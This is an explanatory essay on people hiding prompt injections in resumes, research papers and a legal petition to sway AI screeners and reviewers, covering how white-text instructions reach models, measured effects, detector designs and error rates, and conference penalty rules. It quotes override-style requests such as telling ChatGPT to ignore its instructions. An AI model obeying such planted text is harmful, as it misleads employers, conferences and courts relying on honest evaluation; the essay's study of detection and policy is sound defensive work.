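# Penalizing Attempts to Manipulate AI Evaluators

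## How people try to sway AI evaluators, and how evaluators respond

Employers, scientific conferences and courts now pass many of the documents they receive through an AI evaluator, meaning an AI system that scores, ranks or summarizes submissions for a decision, whether or not a person reviews them afterward. Some of the people who write those documents add material meant only for the software. From here on, an "attempt" means text or data that someone places in a submission to sway an AI evaluator by some route other than the merits, whether or not it works. An employer or conference that finds an attempt can quietly ignore it or penalize its author, and if it chooses a penalty, it must decide how severe to make it.

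In 2025, Louis Taylor, a recruiter in Britain, found a hidden message to ChatGPT in an application for an engineering job. When he turned all the text of the resume black, he saw a line at the bottom that the applicant, 23-year-old Tom Oliver, had typed in white. In it, Oliver asked ChatGPT to ignore its instructions and report that he was exceptionally well qualified. Taylor described this to The New York Times, whose article The Star also ran as *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025).

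Scientists have also hidden requests to AI reviewers in their papers. One preprint (a paper that its authors post online before peer review) from January 2025 has white text in its results section asking any AI reader for only a positive review, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported such requests in 17 preprints on the server arXiv, mostly in computer science, with lead authors from 14 institutions in eight countries. The journal Nature counted 18 soon afterwards. Lin (2026), a psychologist at Yonsei University, also found 18 using keyword searches in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*. Lin treats 18 as a lower bound, since an author can put the request in the copy that goes to a conference and delete it from the public one. Many of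 the requests are worded almost identically, so the authors probably copied them. Smithsonian magazine points to a social media post from November 2024 in which an Nvidia researcher suggested the idea to people tired of harsh AI-written reviews.

### Why the trick can work

A PDF stores a document's characters along with directions for displaying them. Software that prepares the file for a language model commonly extracts the characters and drops the colors and font sizes, so the model receives a white sentence on a white page as ordinary text. The evaluator's instructions, such as "score this CV against our requirements", and the CV then enter the model as one stream of text.

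Engineers can make a database keep commands separate from stored data. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Security researchers call attacks that exploit this weakness prompt injection. Developers can make these attacks harder, for instance by marking outside material as data or by training models to prioritize their operators' instructions, but David C doubts that anyone will ever eliminate them.

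The effect of hidden text varies a lot. Lin cites experiments on AI-written peer reviews in which it raised the average score from 5.34 to 7.99. But in Lin's own trial, the hidden requests had no effect once the user had asked the model for critical comments. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) discusses later tests in which some AI reviewers were still highly vulnerable and others were considerably more resistant.

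There is little evidence beyond anecdote on whether hidden instructions work in hiring. A recent graduate told The New York Times that roughly 60 applications with an ordinary resume had brought her one interview, while roughly 30 with hidden instructions brought six. But she is one person, and she sent the two batches at different times to different employers. Recruiters tend to be dismissive. Mike Peditto, interviewed for *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won't Fool Hiring Algorithms* (Rumage, 2025), thinks very few companies simply ask ChatGPT whether a candidate is good, and says he reads the resume himself before he invites anyone to interview. Recruiters may also see the hidden text, because many hiring systems show them the same extracted text that the model receives.

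Oliver's white line is a hidden instruction, which is concealed text that tells the AI evaluator what to conclude. Hidden content instead consists of keywords, skills or experience that software reads but people cannot see. Job seekers were hiding keywords to get past simple matching software well before language models screened applicants, and hidden content is still far more common than hidden instructions. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found manipulation attempts in about 1 percent of nearly 200,000 resumes, and more than nine in ten of those attempts contained no instruction.

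The difference between hidden instructions and hidden content matters for both defense and blame. A model that has learned to disregard commands inside a resume may take a concealed list of skills at face value, because the words look ordinary. Hidden content can also be true, whereas a hidden instruction is only a request for a verdict, with no claim the evaluator can check. An applicant who hides the word "Python" may know Python well and merely want the software to detect it, but one who hides a fictitious degree is lying about credentials as well as gaming the screen.

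### From ignoring the text to banning the author

The mildest response is to remove or ignore the manipulative text and judge the rest as usual. Dartmouth's advice piece for job seekers, *The new arms race* (2025), warns that employers can strip a file's formatting and remove any prompts before a ranking model reads it. Whoever wrote the manipulative text then loses only the advantage they hoped to gain, and any further loss would be a penalty.

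A light penalty marks the submission down but still lets a strong enough candidate win. Many evaluators impose the harsher penalty of rejection from the start. Natalie Park, a recruiter in North Carolina for the e-commerce company Commercetools, told The New York Times that she finds hidden text almost every week and rejects the candidate each time. Conferences also reject submissions for manipulation. In an interview in Philosophy News' *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review*, an anonymous computer scientist described how a major conference rejected a paper before review because it contained a hidden prompt. One author had added the prompt without consulting the co-authors, and the conference had no explicit rule against it at the time.

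An evaluator can also reach past the offending submission to everything else by the same person. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the rules of the International Conference on Machine Learning, organizers may do this over a single hidden prompt, even where some of the co-authors knew nothing about it. They have shown that they will use so broad a sanction. In 2026, as Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* recounts, they rejected hundreds of papers because the authors had used AI to review other people's work against the rules. (The organizers caught them by planting hidden text of their own.)

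The harshest response is a temporary or permanent ban from future rounds. ICML organizers also keep the names of people who break the ethics rules and may share them with other conferences and journals on request, which could have a similar effect without a formal ban.

Unlike employers, courts can fine people who try to manipulate AI evaluators. In 2026 a labor court in the Brazilian state of Pará fined two lawyers who had put white text addressed to AI systems into a petition. The fine was 10 percent of the value of the claim, according to *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026), a newsletter from the Brazilian law firm Elias, Matias Advogados. Accounts differ on whose AI the lawyers were targeting. OECD's *Lawyers Fined for Attempting to Manipulate Judicial AI System in Pará* (2026) and *AI Prompt Injections*, a note from the American law firm Mintz, both say it was the court's own system.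 But Elias, Matias Advogados describes a command telling any AI tool in the case to prepare a superficial defense, which sounds more like it was aimed at the opposing side.

### Clever or dishonest?

Employers disagree about how to treat hidden instructions, and the New York Times article shows this disagreement among a single firm's clients. When Taylor found the white text, he called Oliver and had what he described as "a bit of an apology, a bit of a laugh." Oliver did not get the job. Some of the managers Taylor recruits for consider the trick a stroke of genius from an original thinker, while others consider it deceit. Fame Razak, a technology consultant in London, received five interview invitations within days of uploading a resume with hidden instructions, but at least one recruiter discovered them and rejected him. The disagreement continued in August 2026, when MATR's *The Invisible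 Font Résumé Hack Is Breaking AI Job Screeners* (2026), written by a recruiter, declined to blame candidates at all and faulted employers for building systems that reward skill at talking to machines.

Razak argued that if agencies may use AI to screen him, he may use it in return. Some scientists go further and argue that hidden prompts affect only reviewers who break the rules, since many conferences forbid reviewers to use AI. A Waseda University professor told Nikkei Asia that the hidden prompt countered "lazy reviewers". The anonymous author in Philosophy News compared it to putting hot sauce in your own lunch to catch the colleague who steals it, since nobody suffers unless somebody breaks the rules.

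The comparison is good, but it doesn't fit what the authors wrote. As Lin points out, someone who only wanted to expose a cheating reviewer could hide a neutral instruction, such as a request to review some other paper, but these authors asked for praise. ICML's organizers compare the hidden prompt to a bribe, since an author who offers one is guilty of misconduct even though the reviewer was never supposed to take it. The organizers of ICLR, another machine-learning conference, treat a hidden prompt that yields a positive AI review as collusion. One co-author, at the South Korean university KAIST, conceded that the prompt was inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn.

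### Two reasons for a penalty

Park rejects people who try this, saying she wants candidates who present themselves honestly. The managers who admire the trick see ingenuity. Both treat the attempt as evidence of what sort of employee the person would be. Peditto draws a narrower inference from hidden keywords, reasoning that a candidate who had the skill would have listed it in black type. The value of such evidence presumably depends on the job. People Matters' *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions* reports that Paul Lee, who runs the captioning company InnoCaption, found about 1,500 characters of white text in an application for a legal and compliance post. A willingness to deceive a checker is more directly relevant to compliance work than to most other jobs.

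Lin wants penalties for another reason, arguing that rules without enforceable consequences will not deter determined people. This argument concerns everyone who might make an attempt next year, so it would hold even if attempts revealed nothing about the people who make them.

Neutralizing manipulation attempts does little to deter them unless it works almost every time. ManpowerGroup, the largest staffing firm in the United States, constantly updates its filters but still discovers some hidden prompts only after they have got through. If neutralizing is the only response, an applicant gains when the hidden text gets through and loses nothing when it doesn't. A penalty adds a risk, which depends on the detection probability (the chance that the evaluator catches an attempt) and the severity (how much the person loses when caught).

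Deterrence also works only on people who know about the policy and believe it. For them to believe it, the evaluator needs commitment, the ability to bind itself to a rule it may later prefer to break. A manager who has promised to reject every offender, and then catches an outstanding engineer, will want to make an exception. If applicants expect exceptions, the promise won't deter them. A manager who cares only about evidence doesn't have this problem, since the evidence may support hiring the engineer anyway. The Brazilian fine shows that a penalty can serve deterrence alone, because a court can fine lawyers for a hidden command without treating their client's claim as weaker.

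### Weighing an attempt as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. If a quarter of all applicants are strong, the odds that any one of them is strong are 1 to 3. After an attempt comes to light, the rule is:

odds after the attempt = odds before the attempt × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often strong candidates make an attempt, divided by how often weak candidates do. An attempt lowers the odds that a candidate is strong if the ratio is below 1, leaves them unchanged if it is exactly 1, and raises them if the ratio is above 1. Taylor's admiring managers are in effect assuming that it is above 1.

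Suppose there are 10,000 applicants, of whom 2,500 are strong. The base rate, the share of submissions that contain an attempt, is 1 percent, in line with the figure from Zhang and colleagues, so there are 100 attempts. Suppose 10 come from strong applicants and 90 from weak ones. The attempt rate is then 0.4 percent among strong applicants and 1.2 percent among weak ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of one third. An attempt therefore lowers the odds that an applicant is strong from 1:3 to 1:9, or from a 25 percent chance to 10 percent.

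However, an evaluator seldom knows for certain that someone made an attempt. Instead, it has a flag, which is a detector's report that a submission contains one. If the detector catches all 100 attempts but also mistakenly flags 1 percent of the 9,900 applicants who made none, it adds 99 false accusations (flags or penalties that fall on people who made no attempt). Nearly half of the 199 flagged people are then innocent. About 35 of the 199, or roughly 18 percent, are strong candidates, so a flag is weaker evidence than a proven attempt.

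The result depends heavily on the base rate, and estimates of it vary. The hiring platform Greenhouse put it at 1 percent of resumes in the first half of 2025, while ManpowerGroup detects hidden text in roughly 10 percent of the resumes it scans with AI, perhaps partly because the two firms count different things. At 10 percent, the same detector would produce 1,000 correct flags and only 90 false ones. Even a detector that never misreads a file can flag an innocent applicant. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers on the resume study, notes in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026) that some applicants may have used templates that already contained hidden text.

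The example used a fixed likelihood ratio, but applicants respond to how evaluators treat them, and game theory has two models of this. In a signaling game, one party knows something about itself that the other cannot observe. It chooses an action, and the other draws a conclusion from that action before responding. In a repeated game, the same parties meet repeatedly, so each can base how it treats the other on what the other did before.

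## Deciding what to forbid

An evaluator that penalizes attempts at manipulation has to tell people in advance what it forbids. The simplest rule bans text that software can read but people can't see. A rule about content would ban text that tells the model what to conclude or makes a false claim, whether or not the text is visible. A rule about intent would ban anything an author adds to get a better verdict than the work deserves.

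Five cases show how these rules differ. One job applicant hides an instruction to rank her first. Another, who knows Python, hides the word "Python", and a third hides a claim to a degree he never earned. A scientist prints a note in ordinary black type telling AI reviewers to call the paper outstanding. Another scientist hides a request that any AI reviewer cite a specific nonexistent article, so that the citation will expose a reviewer who has pasted the paper into a chatbot.

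| Case | Rule against concealment | Rule about content | Rule about intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | Forbids it | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| Hidden but true keywords | Forbids them | Allows them | Depends on the purpose |
| Hidden false credentials | Forbids them | Forbids them | Forbids them |
| Visible self-praise aimed at the model | Allows it | Forbids it if worded as an instruction | Forbids it |
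| Hidden prompt meant only to expose a reviewer | Forbids it | Allows it | Allows it |

A false degree hidden in a résumé is easy to rule out, because employers forbid lying about credentials whether or not the text is visible. It is harder to decide whether an applicant who knows Python may hide the word "Python" in hers. A ban on hidden text would barely burden honest applicants, since they can list their skills in visible text. But it would penalize an applicant who misled no one about her skills, and it would need exceptions for legitimate uses, such as the image descriptions that many PDFs contain for blind readers' software. Under a rule about intent, the answer depends on whether she wanted the software to notice a real skill or repeated the word forty times to outrank people who know the language better.

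A rule about content has a different weakness, because researchers who study prompt injection have to quote the prompts. Lin prints the hidden prompts from all 18 preprints, so a conference that banned such wording outright would have to reject Lin's article.

Rules about concealment and rules about content both fail to cover subtler methods. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes "implicit manipulation", in which authors shape a paper's text or structure to suit the known tendencies of AI reviewers without giving them any instructions. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cites an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing the science raised their AI-review scores by an average of 0.45 points. A rule about intent would forbid this in principle, but nobody could distinguish it from ordinary polishing in practice. A conference that dislikes the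 result would therefore do better to fix its reviewing model than to accuse its authors.

Judging by intent gives the most sensible answers in the table, but organizers can't observe intent. They have to infer it from what the author requested and whether they hid the request. Most rules now in force mix the criteria.

### What conferences and publishers forbid

In July 2025, ICML's organizers added a statement on hidden prompts to the conference's *Publication Ethics*. Under the statement, a hidden prompt is scientific misconduct if the author meant it to obtain a favorable review from a language model. The organizers expressly permit hidden prompts that only detect whether a reviewer is using a language model.

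ICML's 2026 rule is broader. It forbids any attempt at prompt injection, which it defines as inserting "specially crafted text" intended to manipulate language models. The text no longer has to be hidden, and a favorable review is now just one example of what the author might want. The rule covers the scientist's visible note. Read literally, it also covers the trap, because a prompt that makes a model cite a nonexistent article manipulates the model. The organizers did not repeat the 2025 exemption, so an author who wants to set a trap would be wise to ask them first.

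ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), has the easiest rule to follow, because authors don't have to work out what counts as manipulation. They must address all their text to human readers only and make it clearly visible to them. This covers the hidden instruction, the visible note and the trap. The consequences are less clear, because the organizers write in one passage that they "may" reject a manipulative submission without review and in another that they "will". An author who reads only the first could reasonably hope for leniency. The rule also applies to the final version of an accepted paper, and authors may have to retract one that breaks it.

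ACL's general ethics policy is closer to a ban on concealment. *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) prohibits hidden or obscured "prompts or cues" meant to manipulate automated processing, along with content such as illegal material and hate speech. "Cues" presumably covers hidden keywords as well as instructions.

NeurIPS (2026), another large machine-learning conference, strictly prohibits attempts at prompt injection and "other attempts to manipulate reviewing" in a single sentence of its handbook. That sentence doesn't define either term or attach a penalty. For collusion and plagiarism, the organizers list the penalties and promise to notify the accused and consider their answers before deciding. An author accused of prompt injection can't tell from the handbook whether the same promise applies.

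Large publishers have mostly written rules about who may use AI, and for what. *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), a summary from August, sorts uses of AI into permitted, cautionary and forbidden, and refers all other AI-related concerns to the publisher's existing integrity procedures. It contains no rule about text aimed at a reviewer's AI. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) goes much further, urging scientific societies to classify hidden instructions as research misconduct on a par with plagiarism.

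### The trap defense

ICML compares hidden requests to bribes in response to authors who call them traps for lazy reviewers. The comparison isn't perfect, because a reviewer who takes a bribe knows about it, while one who pastes a paper into a chatbot doesn't know that the author is asking for anything. But it still works, because its only purpose is to show that one person's breach doesn't excuse another's.

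A hidden request for praise benefits the person who wrote it, and since conferences accept only a fraction of submissions, it may take a place from someone who submitted an honest paper. The comparison to hot sauce in a stolen lunch leaves out this harm to other authors, because hot sauce hurts only the thief.

The author who made the hot-sauce comparison had a grievance. A reviewer had recommended rejecting one of the author's papers in a review that the author was fairly sure was written by AI, and then ignored all follow-up questions. The other two reviewers had leaned toward acceptance, but the editors did not find a replacement. Nil Mamano, who interviewed the author for the blog of the American Philosophical Association, finds the hidden prompt more understandable as a reaction to that treatment. It may be, and a conference might reasonably consider that when choosing a penalty, but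 a prompt that asks for a positive review does not help the paper get a fair review.

It also works poorly as a trap for reviewers who use AI, because human reviewers write glowing reviews too. Ten of the 18 preprints that Lin found contained only a request for a positive review. Another three contained a detailed outline of which four strengths the model should emphasize and which trivial weaknesses it should admit. It is hard to see how any of these could have exposed a reviewer's use of AI.

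The author conceded to Mamano that a neutral prompt might have been wiser, but objected that a reviewer who noticed an obvious one could work around it. That objection applies to a prompt demanding a risotto recipe, but much less to one that asks for a made-up citation or, as Lin suggests, has the model replace some Latin letters in its review with identical-looking Cyrillic ones.

The case for forbidding authors to set neutral traps is less clear. The traps' purpose is innocent, and authors have more reason than anyone to want AI-written reviews exposed. But organizers now plant hidden prompts of their own, and reviewers can't easily tell who planted the one they find. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), a NeurIPS reviewer says he initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had inserted the organizers'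 prompt. A sensible compromise would be to allow a trap only if the authors report its exact wording when they submit.

This defense does not apply when the conference uses AI to review papers. Since its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) has given every paper an official AI review alongside the human ones, as Lin describes. A hidden request for praise in one of those papers targets a system that the organizers chose to use. Job applicants usually lack this defense too, because employers are entitled to use the software that the applicants are trying to influence.

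### Attempts that fail

A conference could punish only attempts that work. This approach has some support in criminal law, since many legal systems punish a failed attempt more leniently than a completed crime. Also, if no model reads a sentence hidden in white text, nobody loses a place at the conference because of it.

For an AI evaluator, though, a rule that punishes only successful manipulation would be close to useless. An organizer who finds hidden text before review can remove it, so any attempt caught in time fails. The rule would apply only to attempts the organizer missed at first. Even then, the organizer would have to show that the reviewer used AI and that the review would have been less favorable without the prompt.

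Success also depends heavily on luck. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* found that prompt injection produced a perfect score of 10 out of 10 in 30 percent of cases. If only successful attempts were forbidden, two authors could hide the same sentence for the same purpose, and only the one whose paper reached a susceptible model would have broken the rule.

ICLR's program chairs avoid this problem in their 2026 policy by treating the hidden prompt itself as attempted collusion, which violates the conference's code of ethics whether or not the prompt works. If the prompt produces a positive AI-written review, they hold the reviewer accountable too, reasoning that the author has requested and received a favorable review and that reviewers are responsible for whatever their models write.

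"Collusion" is an odd word for this, because the author and the reviewer never agreed on anything, and the reviewer may not have known there was a request. ICLR already requires reviewers to disclose their use of language models and to keep papers confidential, so it hardly needs a collusion charge to penalize a careless reviewer. The label does have one practical merit, since neither party can avoid a penalty by blaming the other.

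Rules for human peer review can also punish the request alone. AAAI (2026) threatens penalties ranging from rejection to multi-year bans for "seeking or arranging" reciprocal reviews, in which two people agree to inflate each other's scores. Someone who proposes such a deal breaks the rule even if the other person refuses.

A rule against attempts can still allow heavier penalties for those that succeed. Lin suggests that institutions may judge a case more severely if the deception is demonstrable and materially affected an editorial decision. That seems right to me for setting penalties, but it is no reason to leave failed attempts unpunished.

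### How much an author must have known

The wording of a hidden prompt shows its purpose, but not who pasted it or what that person understood. In the July 2025 version of the article, Lin called hidden prompts a new form of research misconduct. The version published a year later uses the milder term "questionable research practice", which Lin prefers because it describes the conduct without assuming malice. Authors who copied a prompt they had seen may not have meant to deceive anyone. American research agencies also reserve "misconduct" for fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, so a university may be unable to act on hidden prompts under that term.

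ICML's 2026 rule is stricter on co-authors. Its definition requires that somebody intended to manipulate a model. Once somebody has, ICML may reject all submissions by the same author "regardless whether all authors knew about it", which makes the co-authors strictly liable.

The case for strict liability rests partly on ICML's existing rule that the submitting author must ensure every co-author has seen and approved the final version. Co-authors also expect credit for the whole paper. Ignorance of a hidden prompt is easy to claim and nearly impossible to disprove, so if it were a complete defense, a team could let its most junior member insert the prompt and take the blame. Strict liability gives every co-author a reason to check, which is easy because copying a PDF's text into a plain document usually reveals white type.

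A co-author can read every page of the final version carefully before approving it and still miss hidden text. ICML's rule nevertheless allows it to reject every other submission by each of the paper's authors. Suppose a paper has five authors, each with three other submissions, none of them shared. Rejecting them all would eliminate 15 more papers. If each of those has four other authors, 60 people would lose a paper because of a prompt in a file they had no reason to open. ICML isn't obliged to go that far, but an author who exceeds the page limit or breaks anonymity risks only the paper in question.

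ICML was also strict with reviewers who broke its rules on AI. Its *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) makes no judgment about these reviewers' intentions and states only that they used a language model after agreeing not to. Punishing them is easier to defend than punishing an unknowing co-author who only trusted a colleague, because each of these reviewers personally did what was forbidden.

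A fairer rule would set different standards for penalizing a paper and penalizing the people who wrote it. It makes sense to reject the offending paper whatever its co-authors knew, since all of them would have gained from a better review. But a conference should reject a person's other papers, or pass their name to other conferences, only if there is evidence that they knew about the prompt or ignored an obvious warning. The same distinction would protect a job applicant whose resume template came with hidden text, because an employer could remove the text without treating her as a cheat.

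### Punishment without a rule

The author Mamano interviewed had broken no explicit rule and did not realize the prompt was a problem until the conference rejected the paper for "scientific misconduct". Nobody had consulted the co-authors, and they did not object afterward.

A rule against secretly asking for a good review is worth writing down, because plenty of researchers evidently didn't know that doing so was wrong, or sincerely disagreed. The author still sees nothing wrong with the prompt. Advance notice matters most when people disagree in good faith about what is acceptable. It is also easy to give, since NeurIPS did it in one sentence.

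ICML faced a similar problem in 2025, when it learned of the practice only after choosing which papers to accept. A preliminary investigation found hidden prompts in a handful of accepted papers. ICML contacted the authors and reported them to its oversight committee and board, but let the papers stay. It cited the timing rather than the lack of a specific rule. The conference was about a week away, the authors had probably booked their travel, and rejection seemed too severe.

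Organizers can't list every trick in advance, so they need some general power to deal with new ones. ACL's ethics committee, for example, may act on conduct that no policy covers if it goes against the policy's goals. But ACL limits how it enforces another new rule, which requires authors who discover security weaknesses to warn the affected developers before publishing. Cahill and colleagues specify in the same document that ACL may not apply this requirement to work published before it took effect. Organizers could show similar restraint with new forms of manipulation, using their general power to remove the text or reject the paper and reserving bans and findings of misconduct for conduct they had already forbidden by name.

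## Detecting attempts without accusing the innocent

An employer that forbids hidden text needs software to find it, since recruiters can't examine thousands of files by eye. Some of the software's mistakes hurt people who did nothing wrong. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from the resume study by Zhang and colleagues, who worked with the recruiting software company hireEZ. hireEZ supplied 196,682 resumes without names or contact details. About 83,000 came from a product that matches applicants to jobs. The rest came from the applicant-tracking systems of large employers, with some dating back to 2019.

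### How the detectors work

The researchers built two detectors. The first, the Hybrid Cascade Detector, checks how a PDF displays its text, looking for type smaller than 4 points, colors almost identical to the background, and words that leave almost no visible mark on the page. These checks flag about 2 percent of resumes. A language model then classifies each flagged excerpt as either an attempt to manipulate the screening or a formatting accident. The detector takes a little over a second and costs about a hundredth of a cent per resume.

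The second, the Visual Discrepancy Analyzer, turns each page into an image, which is what a recruiter would see, and separately extracts the text that software would read. A model that handles both images and text then looks for extracted words that don't appear in the image. This method doesn't depend on which trick the applicant used, so it may catch some that the layout rules miss. But it takes about 25 seconds per resume and costs 134 times as much.

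Zhang and colleagues used the layout detector to estimate how common attempts are. It flagged 2,030 of the 196,682 resumes, or about 1 percent. They call this a lower bound because the detector must miss some attempts, but the count also includes false positives, since they estimate that only 86 percent of its flags are correct. At that rate, about 1,750 of the flagged resumes contain real attempts, or 0.9 percent of the collection, plus however many the detector missed.

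Hidden content made up 90.5 percent of the flagged cases from the matching product and 95.7 percent of those from the tracking systems. Most of it listed skills. Some applicants hid a certification or a work history, and others copied the requirements from the job advertisement word for word.

Because this text reads like any other resume, software that examines only the wording is unlikely to find it. The researchers tried three general-purpose detectors of prompt injection on 10,000 resumes, 100 of which contained confirmed attempts. PromptArmor caught only seven of them and PromptGuard only five, because both look for commands. DataSentinel caught 87, but only 0.9 percent of its flags were correct, so it must have flagged more than 9,000 of the 9,900 honest applicants. A vendor could truthfully advertise that DataSentinel catches 87 percent of attempts, but an employer that rejected every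 applicant it flagged would reject nearly everyone.

### Whom each rule would accuse

The researchers compared their two detectors on 62,029 resumes from the matching product for which both gave usable results. Both detectors flagged the same 517 resumes. The layout detector alone flagged another 276, and the image detector alone flagged another 85. The image detector tended to run out of time on unusually long resumes, so these results may not hold for academic CVs of 20 pages or more.

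The researchers then checked flags by hand, counting a flag as correct if the text was really in the file, a person could hardly see it, and it looked like a deliberate attempt to influence the software. When both detectors had flagged a resume, all 100 checked flags were correct. When only the layout detector had flagged it, 60 out of 100 were correct, and when only the image detector had, 41 out of 85 (48 percent) were correct.

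Most of the layout detector's mistakes involved design elements and template leftovers, such as decorative text in the background color or oddly formatted headers and footers. Document conversion software can also leave fragments of a watermark in the file. The image detector's mistakes were often hallucinations, in which its model reported that perfectly visible text was hidden. Applicants can avoid decorative white text, but they can't prevent hallucinations, even by submitting a plain resume.

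Extending these rates to all 878 flagged resumes gives about 724 real attempts. An employer could act on the flags in four ways:

| The employer acts when | People accused | Honest people among them | Known attempts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either detector flags the resume | 878 | About 154 | 0 |
| The layout detector flags it | 793 | About 110 | 41 |
| The image detector flags it | 602 | 44, if all joint flags are correct | About 166 |
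| Both detectors flag it | 517 | None found, but possibly up to 15 | About 207 |

If the employer acted on a flag from either detector, it would accuse about 154 honest people, or 18 percent of everyone accused. If it acted only when both detectors agreed, it would accuse few or none. The researchers found no mistakes among the 100 joint flags they checked, but there could still be some among the other 417. If 3 percent of joint flags were wrong, a random sample of 100 would still contain no mistakes about one time in twenty, so the table allows for up to 15 false accusations. Requiring both detectors to agree would also make the employer miss 207 of the 724 known attempts, which lowers the detection probability to 71 percent at best.

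The case for requiring agreement is stronger than it looks from the overall figures. An employer that drops the requirement accuses 361 more people, of whom about 207 made an attempt and 154 didn't, so 43 percent of the additional accusations are false. The overall rate of false accusations is only 18 percent because it also includes the 517 near-certain cases.

Nobody knows how many attempts both detectors missed. The researchers examined 100 of the 61,151 resumes that neither had flagged and found nothing hidden. This is mildly reassuring, but a sample of that size can't rule out attempts in 3 percent of the unflagged resumes. That would be about 1,800 undetected attempts, more than twice as many as the two detectors found together.

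Requiring both detectors to agree is also cheap, because an employer can run the layout detector on every resume and the image detector only on those the first one flags. For these 62,029 resumes, that would cost about $17, compared with more than $800 for running the image detector on all of them. However, both detectors relied on GPT-5 to judge whether hidden text was deliberate, so they could make the same mistake. A current model might hallucinate less, but an employer would have to repeat the hand checks to find out.

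### Choosing an error rate in advance

A detector can have a very low error rate and still be wrong about every document it flags. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that searches a document for phrases resembling known hidden prompts. When it finds one, it makes an image of that part of the page and runs character recognition on it to check whether the phrase is visible. Murray ran the tool on 3,257 papers accepted at ICML in 2025. It flagged three, less than a tenth of a percent, all by mistake. Character recognition had failed on letters outside the English alphabet in two of the papers and on intentionally tiny print in the third.

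ICML's organizers had reported hidden prompts in a handful of accepted papers that year, so the authors had probably deleted them from the final versions, which would make every flag false. The tool did catch the hidden prompts in all 113 documents that Murray had collected from the web. But Murray had found many of those documents by searching for phrases much like the ones the tool looks for. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well the tool would catch prompts with unusual wording, and none about hidden keywords.

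How many false accusations to accept is a policy question. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, argue that a conference should settle it before seeing any cases. Once organizers have seen the cases, they know whose papers a stricter threshold would spare. The paper is about detecting forbidden uses of AI, but the argument applies equally to hidden text. Acting on any flag from the hireEZ detectors would accuse about one in 400 honest applicants, or around 250 a year for an employer with 100,000 annual applicants.

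To make this choice, an employer should ask the vendor what share of honest applicants the product flags at the setting the employer will use, and how the vendor measured it. The usual measure of a detector's accuracy doesn't show this, because it summarizes performance across every possible threshold. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia imagine a conference with 20,000 submissions, 1 percent of which break a rule. If the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of honest authors, 198 innocent people are accused. If the organizers loosen the threshold until it wrongly flags 5 percent, that number rises to 990, but the detector's overall accuracy score stays the same.

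They also argue that the acceptable error rate depends on what happens after a flag. A rough detector is good enough for choosing which files a person should read, but automatic rejection requires much stronger evidence. Even automatically removing suspicious text can do harm. If the image detector wrongly flags a visible job title as hidden and the software deletes it, the application loses a real qualification even though no one has accused the applicant of anything.

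In 2026, ICML's organizers had an unusually strong test for reviewers who used AI against the rules. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the paper telling any AI to include both in its review. If an honest review happened to contain 100 of the listed phrases, the chance that both chosen phrases were among them would be about (100/170,000)², or one in three million. With roughly 80,000 reviews, the organizers could expect no coincidental matches. They still had a person inspect every flagged review, in case the reviewer had only mentioned finding the hidden instruction.

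An organizer looking for text that authors have hidden can't calculate the error rate this way, because the authors choose the words. The organizer can measure it only by checking a sample of flags by hand, as the hireEZ researchers did, and repeating the check whenever the detector or the kind of document changes.

### Who put the text there?

For all 100 joint flags, the researchers confirmed that the text was there and looked deliberate. They couldn't confirm that the applicants knew about it, because the resumes were anonymous and the researchers contacted nobody. If an applicant had downloaded a template without knowing it contained a hidden list of skills, the researchers would still have counted the flag as correct.

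Hidden keywords could come from a template, but also from a paid resume writer who adds them to get better results for clients, without telling them. An AI tool that tailors resumes to job advertisements could do the same. The hidden copies of job requirements in the study are what one would expect from such a tool, although an applicant could also have pasted them in by hand.

A scientific paper often has several authors, any of whom may be able to edit the file. Frank Rudzicz, a computer scientist at Dalhousie University in Canada, co-authored two papers that contained hidden prompts. According to The Washington Post's *Researchers are cheating peer review by hiding AI prompts in papers* (2025), Rudzicz told the statistician Andrew Gelman that a co-author had inserted the prompts without his knowledge. He also condemned the practice as completely contrary to academic integrity.

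Somebody could also plant hidden text to get another person into trouble. A co-author with a grudge could add a hidden sentence to a paper just before the deadline. A rival could apply for a job in someone else's name, using a resume with hidden instructions, and many employers wouldn't check who had sent it before rejecting it. This danger is mostly hypothetical for papers and resumes, though website owners have long worried about competitors sabotaging their search rankings. Framing someone achieves little if the evaluator ignores hidden text, but it becomes much more tempting if a single hidden sentence can get a person banned.

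In 2026, Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, rejected a paper he was reviewing for NeurIPS because of a hidden prompt that the organizers themselves had planted. The planted prompts told any language model to use telltale phrases such as "The claims of the paper". Auer told The Transmitter that he sometimes converts PDFs into Word documents, which makes some hidden prompts visible. He withdrew his flag on the first of his eight assigned papers only after he found hidden prompts in a second and saw other researchers discussing them on Reddit.

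If Auer had reviewed only one paper, he might never have noticed the mistake. He suspects other reviewers have rejected papers for the same reason. The organizing committee says it has replied to every reviewer who noticed the prompts and told them not to penalize individual papers. But it can't reply to a reviewer who notices a prompt and lowers the score without telling anyone.

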